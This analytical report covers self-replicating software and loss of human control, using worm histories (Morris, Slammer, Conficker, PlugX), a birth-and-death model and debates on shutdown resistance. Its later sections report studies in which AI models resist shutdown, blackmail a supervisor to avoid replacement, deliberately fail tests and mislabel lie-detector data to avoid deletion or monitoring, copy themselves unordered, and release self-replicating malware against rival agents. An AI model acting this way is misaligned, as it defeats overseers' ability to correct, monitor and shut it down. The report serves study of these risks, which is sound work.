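Someone can control every copy of a program they encounter and still not control the population of copies. During the Slammer outbreak, any owner could restart their machine to stop the copy on it, but nobody could stop the outbreak. Air and colleagues likewise argue that AI agents that spread by themselves have no single point of containment, so stopping them requires disabling every copy.

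Removing every copy of a self-replicating program quickly becomes difficult as the number of copies grows, even if each copy is no better at resisting removal. If defenders have an independent 99 percent chance of removing each copy, they have about a 90 percent chance of removing all of ten copies, but with a thousand copies the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

But removing every copy is a demanding standard. Farmers have weeds under control if the weeds don't spread, even though some always survive. By that standard, defenders control a worm if they remove copies faster than new ones appear. They would need to remove every copy only if one surviving copy could do serious harm or start a new outbreak.

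The people who can stop the software also change as copies spread. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish AI agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and agents on the open internet, where there is no central authority. While BobClaw and its copy run on servers that Alice rents, she can stop both. If copies move to strangers' accounts, stopping them takes cooperation between hosting companies, model providers and perhaps several governments. Reid and colleagues list replicating populations of agents among the possible system-level failures, and warn that some failures are beyond any single organisation's control.

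### Slammer, PlugX and a criminal's AI worm

At least four groups may have or lose control of self-replicating software: its author, whoever operates it, the people whose computers it uses, and society. These groups often differ in how much control they have. PlugX's operators lost control of it when they lost the address it connected to, and the researchers who took over that address gained some control. The owners of the infected computers had never controlled it.

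Suppose a criminal releases a worm like Guan and colleagues' and keeps a way to send it orders. The victims can't stop it and the police may not be able to either, but the criminal can. Under the international report's definition, this isn't loss of control, because someone still controls the worm. If the criminal loses the password for sending orders, the same situation counts as loss of control, although nothing has changed for the victims.

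This result makes some sense, because the definition picks out the cases where defenders cannot regain control by finding the person who has it. Arresting the criminal who controls a worm, or seizing the server, might end the problem, but an arrest won't help if nobody can give the worm orders. The definition is a poor measure of danger, though, since a worm controlled by a malicious person may do more harm than one that nobody controls.

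Slammer and PlugX fail most of the definitions because they are not AI. The table leaves out that requirement to show whether anything else excludes them. The verdicts are inferences from the wording of each definition.

| Definition | Slammer | PlugX | Criminal's AI worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Only if the clean-up was costly enough | Only the copies that cannot receive commands | Only if the criminal cannot stop it |
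| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No, because restarting and patching offered a clear path | Only the copies that cannot receive commands | Only if the criminal cannot stop it |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Yes, during the outbreak | Only the copies that cannot receive commands | Depends on whether the criminal's control counts |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, during the outbreak | Only the copies that cannot receive commands | Depends on whether the criminal's control counts |
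| Uuk and colleagues | No, because it never interpreted instructions | No, because it only follows commands literally | No, if it does what the criminal intended |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for network operators | Yes, for owners who cannot keep it off their machines | Yes, for the victims |

Uuk and colleagues' definition is the only one that excludes Slammer for anything like a lack of intelligence. It involves misinterpreting instructions, which Slammer cannot do because it cannot interpret them. The Singapore definition excludes Slammer because people could easily remove it, so a fixed-code worm that was harder to remove would meet that definition.

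### Why companies stopped using replication as a threshold

AI developers used to treat self-replication as a warning sign in its own right. Anthropic's scaling policy, which commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for its third level of safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and version 3, from 2026, dropped it from the thresholds for that level. OpenAI moved self-replication out of the categories it tracks, which can hold up a release, and into a list of research topics for abilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Abilities on that list cannot hold up a release.

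Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses four kinds of catastrophic risk: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. Replication is not among them. The closest risk it covers is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its weights to an outside server and runs there unsupervised. Anthropic treats this as one of eight ways sabotage could happen.

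Anthropic considered this a minor route to catastrophe for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, for several reasons. It found no sign of hidden goals that would lead the model to try. If the model did try, it would probably reveal its plan in its written reasoning, and it would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. If it escaped, it would have to pay for computing power or steal it, and might shut down because of a lack of money or a technical fault. Even a successful escape seemed less likely to lead to disaster than most of the other routes. Anthropic added that catching a model trying to escape could reduce future risk by more than an escape would increase it.

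The tests that Air and colleagues published three months later weaken the argument about money. The same model usually took over a machine and got a language model running on it, and a model that can do that doesn't need to rent computers. The tests didn't involve getting Claude's own weights out of Anthropic, so the argument that this would be difficult and conspicuous still holds. The report also acknowledges that an escaped model could make its weights easier for criminals to steal, even if the model achieved nothing.

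Other companies also focus on whether a model would work against its overseers. Chin and colleagues report that xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy, and that Meta's examples of worrying abilities include noticing tests and behaving differently under monitoring. Google DeepMind considers whether models could undermine human control. These are reasonable ways to look for active loss of control, but they would reveal little about a system that people lose control of only because it has so many copies.

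A threshold for releasing new models would not stop most of the replicators in this report. The AI worms ran on open-weight models that anyone could already download, and BobClaw uses whatever model its provider sells. For these replicators, the important decisions come after a model's release, when a provider notices strange queries or a hosting company notices that one customer's agent has opened forty accounts.

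## How software spreads and persists without a purpose

A stray copy of a program can disappear or become a million copies, depending mostly on how quickly copies make new copies and how quickly people remove them. Biologists use the same two rates for bacteria in a birth-and-death model. The model includes no plan and no communication between copies, but it explains much of what happened in four well-documented outbreaks.

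### Two rates

Suppose each copy makes b new copies a day on average, and people remove copies at a rate of d per copy per day, so a copy lasts 1/d days on average. Each copy then makes an average of b/d new copies before somebody removes it, which is called the reproduction number. If b is greater than d, the population tends to grow, doubling every ln 2 / (b − d) days.

Even then, an outbreak can die out early through bad luck. Let q be the chance that a single copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The first thing that happens to the copy is either removal, with probability d/(b + d), or copying, with probability b/(b + d). After it copies itself there are two copies, and both lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

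q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b, and the correct value is the smaller of the two. If an outbreak starts from n copies that behave independently, and b is greater than d, the chance that all their lines die out is therefore (d/b)ⁿ.

If each copy makes new copies at a rate of b = 0.3 per day and is removed at a rate of d = 0.2 per day, it lasts five days and makes 1.5 new copies on average, and the population doubles about every 7 days. An outbreak has a 67 percent chance of dying out by itself if it starts from one copy, but less than a 2 percent chance if it starts from ten.

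These formulas have no term for goals or intelligence. Goals and intelligence can matter only by changing b or d, as a worm does if it finds a second way into a machine or hides from the machine's owner. The table shows the effects of such changes.

| Case | b | d | Reproduction number | Growth | One copy dies out | All ten die out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | Doubles in 6.9 days | 67% | 1.7% |
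| Copying twice as fast | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | Doubles in 1.7 days | 33% | 0.002% |
| Removal half as fast | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | Doubles in 3.5 days | 33% | 0.002% |
| Removal slightly faster | 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.1 | Doubles in 23 days | 90% | 35% |
| Removal twice as fast | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | Halves in 6.9 days | 100% | 100% |

The rates can also change for ordinary reasons. If a computer's owner goes on holiday, d falls as much as it would if the worm hid.

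### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes an endless supply of machines. As a worm that picks its targets at random spreads, more of its attempts reach machines that already have a copy. If a fraction f of the vulnerable machines have one, the copying rate falls to b(1 − f). In the starting case, if cleaned machines can be reinfected, growth stops when 0.3 × (1 − f) = 0.2, which means a third of the vulnerable machines are infected. Patches also shrink the supply. If people patch more than a third of the vulnerable machines before the worm arrives, the number of copies can't grow.

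The model also assumes that b and d stay constant. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tried standard epidemic models on almost six years of data about the Conficker worm and abandoned them. A classic model fitted the data reasonably well, but it assumes that cleaned machines are never reinfected, and reinfection was a major problem for some companies. For some countries, quite different rates fitted the data equally well. Such models are more useful for explaining how an outbreak first grows than for predicting when it will end.

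Finally, the extinction formula treats each removal as a separate event. A coordinated clean-up can remove thousands of copies at once, for example with a patch that installs itself or a command that every copy executes. When no such measure exists, defenders face structural shutdown resistance, in which the number and spread of the copies make them hard to stop, even if no copy protects itself. The machines belong to people who don't know one another, many of whom don't know they have a copy.

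### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris wrote the Internet Worm of 1988, also known as the Morris worm, as a first-year graduate student at Cornell. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to expose weaknesses in network security with a program that would spread widely without attracting attention.

The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, because several copies would slow the machine down and reveal the worm. Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely answer yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. Shutting down a computer erased the worm. Computers were typically shut down every week or two, and Morris expected this to remove the extra copies.

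Under the birth-and-death model, this rule left little room for error. Suppose each copy contacts m infected machines a day. It then makes m/7 surplus copies a day, while weekly shutdowns remove each copy at a rate of 1/7 a day. The reproduction number of the surplus is therefore (m/7) / (1/7) = m. The surplus stays small only if m is below 1, and the worm tried its neighbours far more often than once a day.

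Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, found that Morris's misjudged ratio was only part of the problem. One copy in seven never checked for others and became, in Spafford's word, "immortal". When two copies did find each other, the one due to quit spent a long time guessing passwords before it did. A faulty loop also made copies keep infecting machines on their local network.

Morris had no way to call the worm back. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he and a friend at Harvard sent anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Administrators lost the use of machines that had filled with copies. Programmers at Berkeley published a stopgap in less than 12 hours and patches for all the flaws by the following evening. News of the fixes spread slowly, partly because some sites had disconnected from the network to protect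 themselves.

Dealing with the Morris worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000, according to the Second Circuit. Spafford (1991) notes in *The Internet Worm Incident* that the network had more than 60,000 computers, but the worm could run on only two families of them. It altered no files except its own. The damage was limited to overloaded machines because Morris hadn't written the worm to do anything worse, and it ended when people closed the few security holes the worm used.

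The overload served nobody's purpose. No part of the code was written to cause it, and Morris had tried to prevent it because it would expose the worm.

### Slammer

Slammer spread too fast for anyone to send a warning. Moore and colleagues found that its population initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, which means each copy infected a new machine about every 12 seconds. If administrators had cleared each infected machine within an hour on average, the reproduction number would still have been about 300. To bring it below one, they would have needed to clear each machine within about 12 seconds on average.

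Slammer spread this fast because it was simple. It fitted into a single packet of data and needed no reply from the machines it contacted. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to wait for a reply from each machine, and its population took 37 minutes to double. A more intelligent worm that examined each target first would have had a much lower b, at least while vulnerable machines were plentiful.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that after about three minutes, copies of the worm were probing more than 55 million addresses a second. By then the copies were competing for network capacity, which slowed their growth more than any defender had. Many sites began to block the worm's traffic within an hour. This freed their networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had a copy.

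Even this late response depended on luck. Slammer used a channel that few essential services needed, so blocking that channel disrupted little. Moore and colleagues say that if the worm had used the channel for web pages or for looking up internet names, blocking the channel could have done more harm than the worm did. Structural shutdown resistance can therefore come from the software's surroundings as well as from the number of copies, if people can't stop the copies without also stopping something they need.

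Nobody controlled Slammer after its release. The operators of the affected networks lost control of them for hours, then regained almost all of it using filters, restarts and a patch Microsoft had released months before. Meanwhile, airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines failed, and an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of its data-entry terminals. Nearly all this harm came from the volume of Slammer's traffic.

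The worm did no further damage because its author had included no destructive instructions. Nicholas Weaver, who helped analyse the worm, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. Moore and colleagues also describe a quieter version that would stop sending after ten minutes. It would have taken hours or days to identify, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

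### Conficker

The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, was built to receive instructions from its author. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for new instructions. The author had to register only one of these addresses to reach the copies, so cutting the author off meant blocking all 250 every day.

Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet names worked together to do this. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that Conficker's author responded with a new version. It chose from 50,000 addresses a day, across more than a hundred national and other domains, and let infected computers pass updates directly to one another. Each computer tried only 500 of those addresses, so a single address that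 the defenders missed would have reached about 1 percent of the computers that day.

The defenders made a few mistakes, and the author moved nearly a million computers to this version. In April 2009, some of those computers began installing fake antivirus software. Close to a million people paid between $50 and $100 for it, according to Asghari and colleagues.

The author never regained control of the millions of other copies. The working group regards preventing this as its biggest success, and its inability to clean the infected computers as its biggest failure. The defenders held the addresses that the copies contacted, so they could count the machines that called in. But the author had used encryption to stop anyone else who registered an address from taking over the copies. This also made it harder for the defenders to command them, and nobody controlled most of the copies.

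The worm kept spreading despite the blocking, and infections in a typical country peaked nearly two years after it began, around the end of 2010. Asghari and colleagues think the worm had run out of vulnerable machines by then. Microsoft's patch came too early to explain the timing of the peak, and the arrests over the fake antivirus software didn't happen until 2011.

After the peak, infections fell by 37 percent a year in the median country, and nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the outbreak began. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but infections there fell no faster than elsewhere.

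One possible reason is that internet providers didn't bother to contact customers about a worm that nobody could command. If so, cutting off the author lowered d by removing the main reason to clean up. The providers would have been wrong to ignore the worm. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's addresses with those of GameoverZeus, a more dangerous network of infected computers, and found that 15 percent of the GameoverZeus addresses were on both lists. The overlap was 6 percent when they compared the lists day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses.

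Conficker's early success owed a lot to its author's intelligence. The author released five versions in less than five months, and the second could also spread through USB drives and weak passwords. Later versions turned off Windows updates and blocked security companies' websites. This is a simple form of behavioural shutdown resistance, in which a system acts to prevent its own removal, so the number of copies wasn't the only reason Conficker was hard to stop. But the author wrote these defences in advance, and the worm lasted for years after he or she abandoned it.

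It is less clear why Conficker did so little with millions of computers. In its review, the Rendon Group considers that the blocking may have worked, the publicity may have frightened the author, and the author may never have intended anything more. The group could not settle the question because nobody had publicly identified the author. The defenders deserve some credit for limiting the harm, but it is impossible to say how much.

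### PlugX

The spies who used PlugX appear to have abandoned it. When Aimé and Meslay of the security company Sekoia checked its server in September 2023, it did not respond. They took over the server's internet address for $7 and soon received about a thousand requests a second.

This PlugX variant, from 2020, was designed to reach computers that are not connected to any network. When someone opens an infected USB drive and clicks on what seems to be its contents, PlugX shows them their files, so that nothing looks wrong, and copies itself to the computer. It then infects other drives that people plug in. Travellers carried infected drives to other countries. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Szappanos reports an outbreak in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and another in Ghana, 10,000 miles away, the following January.

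Sekoia told The Record that it had expected a few thousand victims. Instead, between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses connected each day, and 2.5 million connected over six months. The daily figure is a better guide to the number of infected computers because many computers change address often. Computers infected with Conficker used 223 million addresses in 2009, although the highest estimate of their number was 15 million. The Paris prosecutor's press release, quoted in Senki's *PlugX Infections*, puts the number of PlugX victims at several million, which is probably too high for the same reason. These counts also do not show whether PlugX was still growing, since new infections may only have replaced old ones.

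Unlike Conficker, PlugX was easy to command. It had weak encryption and a built-in command to delete itself, so whoever held the address could clean an infected computer with a single reply. But any infected USB drive would stay infected and could reinfect the computer later. Aimé and Meslay devised a second method that also cleans drives, but it works only on those plugged in at the time and changes files on other people's drives. The authorities mostly used the self-delete command.

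French police had taken control of the server by July 2024, according to Courthouse News, and worked with the FBI to delete PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The Justice Department announced the result in January 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that elsewhere, 34 countries asked for records of their infected networks, but only ten carried out a clean-up. That campaign sent 59,475 clean-up messages to 5,539 addresses, an average of about eleven each. The repeated messages may have been sent because some addresses served several infected computers, or because drives reinfected cleaned computers.

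Control of PlugX passed from its operators to nobody, then to two researchers and finally to the police. But whoever controls the server can command only the computers that contact it. A computer with no internet connection, the kind PlugX was designed to reach, will never receive the command to delete the worm, and neither will an infected drive that stays unplugged. Aimé and Meslay call the worm "nearly unstoppable" because of the way it spreads.

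The French prosecutor says PlugX was used for espionage. The spying seems to have stopped because the operators lost interest or lost their server. It did not resume because researchers took over the server's address, which anyone else could have bought for $7.

### Nuisance or loss of control

One could accept all this and still say that these worms were only nuisances. People who worry about losing control of AI have in mind something that could permanently take decisions out of human hands, not a few days of network trouble, some fake antivirus software or a spying program whose output nobody reads.

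The objection is right about the harm these four worms did, but other fixed-code worms did much more. Guan and colleagues note that WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service and that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017. These examples answer the objection only weakly, because both worms carried instructions that made files unusable. They mainly show that harm depends on what a worm does to each machine, whereas the difficulty of stopping it depends on b and d. If Slammer had waited ten minutes and then erased every disk, it would have spread just as fast and done far more damage.

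The mild outcomes are weak evidence that people can cope with software they don't control. Defenders stopped none of the four worms before it had spread widely. Morris and Slammer's author wrote nothing destructive, Conficker's author went no further than fraud, and PlugX's operators abandoned it. The harm was limited mostly because the people who might have used the copies held back, and defenders can't rely on that next time.

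The objection is stronger about how long a loss of control could last. The owners of infected machines could always restart, clean or replace them, and each worm depended on weaknesses its author had chosen. The four cases show that people can be unable to stop a population of copies that has no purpose, for hours with Slammer and for years with Conficker. They don't show that such a population could do lasting damage to society while defenders keep fixing the weaknesses it uses.

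The copies would then need a source of new attacks to keep spreading. An AI worm can devise these attacks itself. Conficker got its new methods from its author, and it stopped changing when the author stopped supplying them.

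## Resisting shutdown: when a system acts to keep running

Conficker switched off Windows updates because its author had written that defence into the code. An agent built on a language model could devise such a defence itself if it had a reason to keep running. According to a theory older than language models, nobody would need to give it that reason deliberately, because an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it is still running.

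### Why almost any goal favours staying on

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that a system with an objective would resist shutdown, for instance by copying itself, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *SurvAIval*. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the general idea into a thesis he called instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with different final goals are likely to share some intermediate aims, because those aims are useful for many goals in many situations. Staying in operation is the standard example, and gathering resources is another.

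Suppose Alice asks BobClaw to watch an online shop for a year and write to her when a certain price falls. Each server it could run on has a 50 percent chance of going down during the year. If the servers fail independently, the chance that at least one copy lasts the year rises from 50 percent with one copy to 75 percent with two and 88 percent with three, each on a separate server. Alice didn't mention survival, but copying itself would help BobClaw do what she asked.

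Several things must be true before a system resists shutdown for this reason:

1. It has a goal that its actions can affect.
2. It is more likely to reach that goal if it keeps running.
3. It can work this out, which takes some ability to plan.
4. It can do something about being shut down.
5. Nothing else it aims at, such as doing what people ask, outweighs the gain.

Slammer fails at the third step, since it could not work anything out. A chess program plans well but fails at the fourth step, because none of its moves affects its off switch. Some goals fail at the second step, such as the final goal of being shut down, which Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving a system in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. They have to answer the worry that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down.

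### What the critics dispute

Most of the philosophical argument is about the fifth step. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals. Watching the shop gives BobClaw a reason to stay on, but if it also aims to respect Alice's wishes, her request to stop may give it a stronger reason to shut down. Nobody can tell which reason is stronger without knowing all the agent's goals and how it weighs them.

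Thorstad also objects that the argument is supposed to show a danger of existential catastrophe, but such a catastrophe would hinder most goals. This objection matters less for worms, which can be a serious problem without threatening humanity. Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations.

In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considered how a rational agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would still tend to favour options that leave less to chance and keep more choices open later. But he thought these tendencies gave only weak support to the prediction that a very intelligent machine would bring disaster.

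Others have tried to prove that resistance is likely. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that most reward functions, the rules that score outcomes for an agent, favour avoiding shutdown if being off is permanent. Much of the reasoning is counting. Suppose a system could end up in any of five lasting conditions, including being off, and each is equally likely to score highest. The chance that being off scores highest is then one in five, and with a hundred conditions it falls to one in a hundred.

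Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar applied similar reasoning to trained systems in 2023. They assumed that training determines how a system behaves in situations it has met but leaves every way of scoring new situations equally likely. Thorstad finds this implausible because someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably leave an albino snake alone too, and language models also carry lessons over to unfamiliar cases. He is right that the assumption is far too strong, but experiments are needed to show how well a model carries over the lesson "let people switch you off".

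In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) starts from an agent's preferences and so does not need to count goals. As an invented example, suppose an agent expects a result worth 100 if it stays on and 40 if it goes off, and someone has an even chance of pressing the off button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected result is worth 70. If it can cut the chance of a press to 10 percent, that rises to 94. If it tries to press the button itself, with a 90 percent chance of success, the expected result is worth only 46. The agent therefore tries to prevent the press. If being off were worth more than staying on, it would try to press the button, and it has no reason to do either only if it doesn't care which happens. Thornley proves a general version of this for agents that meet six conditions, including that they care about results and not about whether they have tampered with the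 button.

Thorstad replies that a request to shut down also gives the system information. If Alice urgently tells BobClaw to stop, it may conclude that carrying on would do harm, and lower the value it assigns to staying on from 100 to 20. Interfering is then worth 22, and pressing the button is worth 38. An agent that respects people's wishes may also object to tampering in itself once someone has asked it to stop.

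Both replies assume the agent cares what people want. That is a fair assumption about BobClaw, but an AI worm ordered to spread has no reason to take a defender's request as evidence that spreading is a bad idea. Thorstad's answer to Thornley is therefore weakest for the software defenders most need to stop.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues have tried to train the preference for longer runs out of simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Their agents choose at random between short and long runs, then collect as many coins as they can. Thorstad objects that such an agent will pass up a long run half the time, even when it would yield far more coins. That is a drawback for a commercial product. It would be a small drawback in software that copies itself, but only the people who train the model can train it to behave this way.

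### The shutdown tests and the ambiguity objection

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

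Telling the models to allow the shutdown lowered the rate of resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of runs when told that shutdown came before everything else. *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites rates of up to 97 percent despite explicit instructions not to interfere. That figure is probably higher because of where the instruction appeared, which Palisade varied along with the wording.

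Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models simply didn't know which instruction to follow. For *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Instructions to the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| The same, plus a warning to allow any shutdown | 84% |
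| Shutdown takes precedence, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with shutdown only after the work is finished | 100% |

They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to hand in answers early, so the 7 percent is not comparable with Palisade's figures. The clearer instructions also worked every time on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs of each version.

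The model's written reasoning supports their explanation. In a third of the failures in the first version and 89 percent of those in the second, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Mistaking a shutdown warning for part of a puzzle is a hazard, but a different one from trying to preserve itself.

The last row is the best evidence against a drive to survive, because a system that wanted to survive would have as much reason to resist shutdown after finishing its work as before. The runs that mentioned wiping are weaker evidence, because they also included a clear order to comply. Even with no failures in a thousand runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent.

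Palisade's researchers don't disagree about the cause, and the title of their 2026 paper attributes resistance to shutdown to incomplete tasks. People still disagree about how reassuring this is. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one side argued that instrumental convergence predicts that a system will stay on to finish a task, and that a model could rediscover the same reasoning with every new task. The other side was less worried about a goal that comes from the prompt, because the prompt can also limit it.

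For self-replicating software, the remedy that worked every time for Gemini is available only while somebody can still edit the prompt.

### Threats of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a simulated company in which Claude Opus 4 read emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Models from five companies chose blackmail in 79 to 96 percent of cases, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute.

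Most of the models still resorted to blackmail when the researchers gave them no particular goal and said that the replacement had the same aims. This is hard to explain as a means to an assigned task. Some models wrote that they doubted the replacement really had the same aims, but others wrote that self-preservation was essential without raising that doubt. The artificial setup may also have affected the results. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test.

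Resistance is much rarer in ordinary work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, such as finishing an analysis before a machine shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as interfering with the shutdown, that the rules usually forbade. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those.

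Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut would finish the job, raised the rate of rule-breaking by 15.7 percentage points. Stressing how critical the job was or adding an existential threat had no comparable effect. So these models mostly broke the rules when they had no other way to finish.

### Who bears the cost

Zhang, Li and colleagues designed *SurvAIval* partly to find out whom an agent's resistance protects. A simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or give up its computing power, and then leaves the agent alone. The researchers ran 15 models through 142 scenarios, for 6,944 runs in all. The agents resisted in 26.4 percent of runs overall, with rates ranging from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

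They also built matched pairs of scenarios that keep the decision the same but change who or what it affects. In two of these pairs, the agents' behavior differed in ways that an unfinished task does not explain. In the first, an agent labelling transcripts to train a lie detector mislabelled deceptive ones in 21 percent of cases when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7 percent when it would monitor someone else. In the second, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a test in 24 percent of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 percent when it had no such consequence.

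Other pairs suggest the opposite. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted slightly more often when a cost cut threatened an ordinary tool (64 percent) than when it threatened the agent itself (51 percent).

Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode cut the share of runs in which resistance blocked the desired outcome from 24 to 12 percent. The share in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10 to 3 percent, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12 percent. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent had roughly the opposite effect. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, but here the stated reasons and the behaviour changed together.

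### Copying that nobody ordered

Pan and colleagues' shutdown notice may have prompted the copying. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to avoid this. They put agents in charge of a service on a cluster of machines, and starting another copy of the service also started another copy of the agent. For commercial models, the copy included the agent's software but not the model's weights. The instructions never mentioned copying. They ran ten trials in each of two situations for each of 21 models and model settings.

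In the first situation, demand rose and the agent had to bring response times back to normal. Making some copies was a sensible solution, so the researchers measured how often an agent made more than the three it needed. Fourteen of the 21 agents did so at least once. In the second situation, an automatic process kept removing the agent's copies.

| Model | Trials with too many copies, high demand | Trials with too many copies, threat of removal |
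|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |

Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that a threat to survival can trigger aggressive copying. But in the second situation, the agent's stated mission was to "ensure your core service remains continuously available", so the experiment cannot show whether the agent was trying to survive or following instructions. Replacing lost copies was part of its task, and only the copies it made beyond those replacements need another explanation.

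*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports the same instructions and results, so it is not independent confirmation, but its case studies help explain the surplus. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a stable replacement for the shrinking service, checked the old one, found it still shrinking and started a second replacement. Survival did not require the second one, so the agent probably failed to recognise that it had finished.

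In a further test, the researchers forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources. o4-mini then copied itself in two out of ten trials, down from nine. When the researchers also told the agents that failure would mean shutdown and replacement, o4-mini copied itself in three. Zhang, Yu and colleagues treat this as a sign that survival pressure can override a ban, but one extra trial out of ten could easily be chance.

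*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use. It ran the experiment 120 times per model and gave each set of agents four hours.

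All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and wrote and released self-replicating malware. Nobody had told them to make anything that copied itself. The malware replicated, but Anthropic does not report that Claude copied itself, or say how many runs produced such code.

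This looks much more like persistence at a task than a drive to survive. The orders conflicted, and an agent that gave way would have lost only its assignment. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, and in several the agents held a contest between the three versions and the losers gave way, accepting the winner's language. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended the conflict by force or never settled it. The Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace, so greater ability did not reliably prevent harm along the way.

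### Survival, task or imitation

Three explanations fit most of this behaviour. A system might have survival as a goal in itself, it might keep running in order to complete a task, or it might be continuing a familiar kind of story. On the third, Daily AI Bites (2026) quotes Anthropic as tracing Claude's blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The table shows what each explanation predicts if the experimenter changes one thing.

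| Change | Survival as a goal | Means to a task | Imitation of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | Depends on how dramatic the scene still is |
| A trusted replacement will finish the task | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | Continues if the scene still resembles the stories |
| The threat is to an ordinary tool that the task needs | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Resistance weakens |
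| The same facts appear in a dull, routine message | No change | No change | Resistance weakens |

The DeepMind test made the first change, and resistance stopped. Anthropic's blackmail test came close to the second, and most models still resisted, although some distrusted the replacement. *SurvAIval* made the third and found about as much resistance as before. It also found that how often agents blocked shutdown depended on how dramatically the scenario described the consequences, which is some evidence for imitation.

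Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes such behaviour to pursuing goals with tools and an awareness of the situation, not to a survival instinct. This explanation fits the maths tests and the conflict between the three Claudes, but it fits the lie detector and the deliberately failed test less well, unless those agents had a wider goal that replacing them would have hindered. Different models probably resist for different reasons, and one model may have several.

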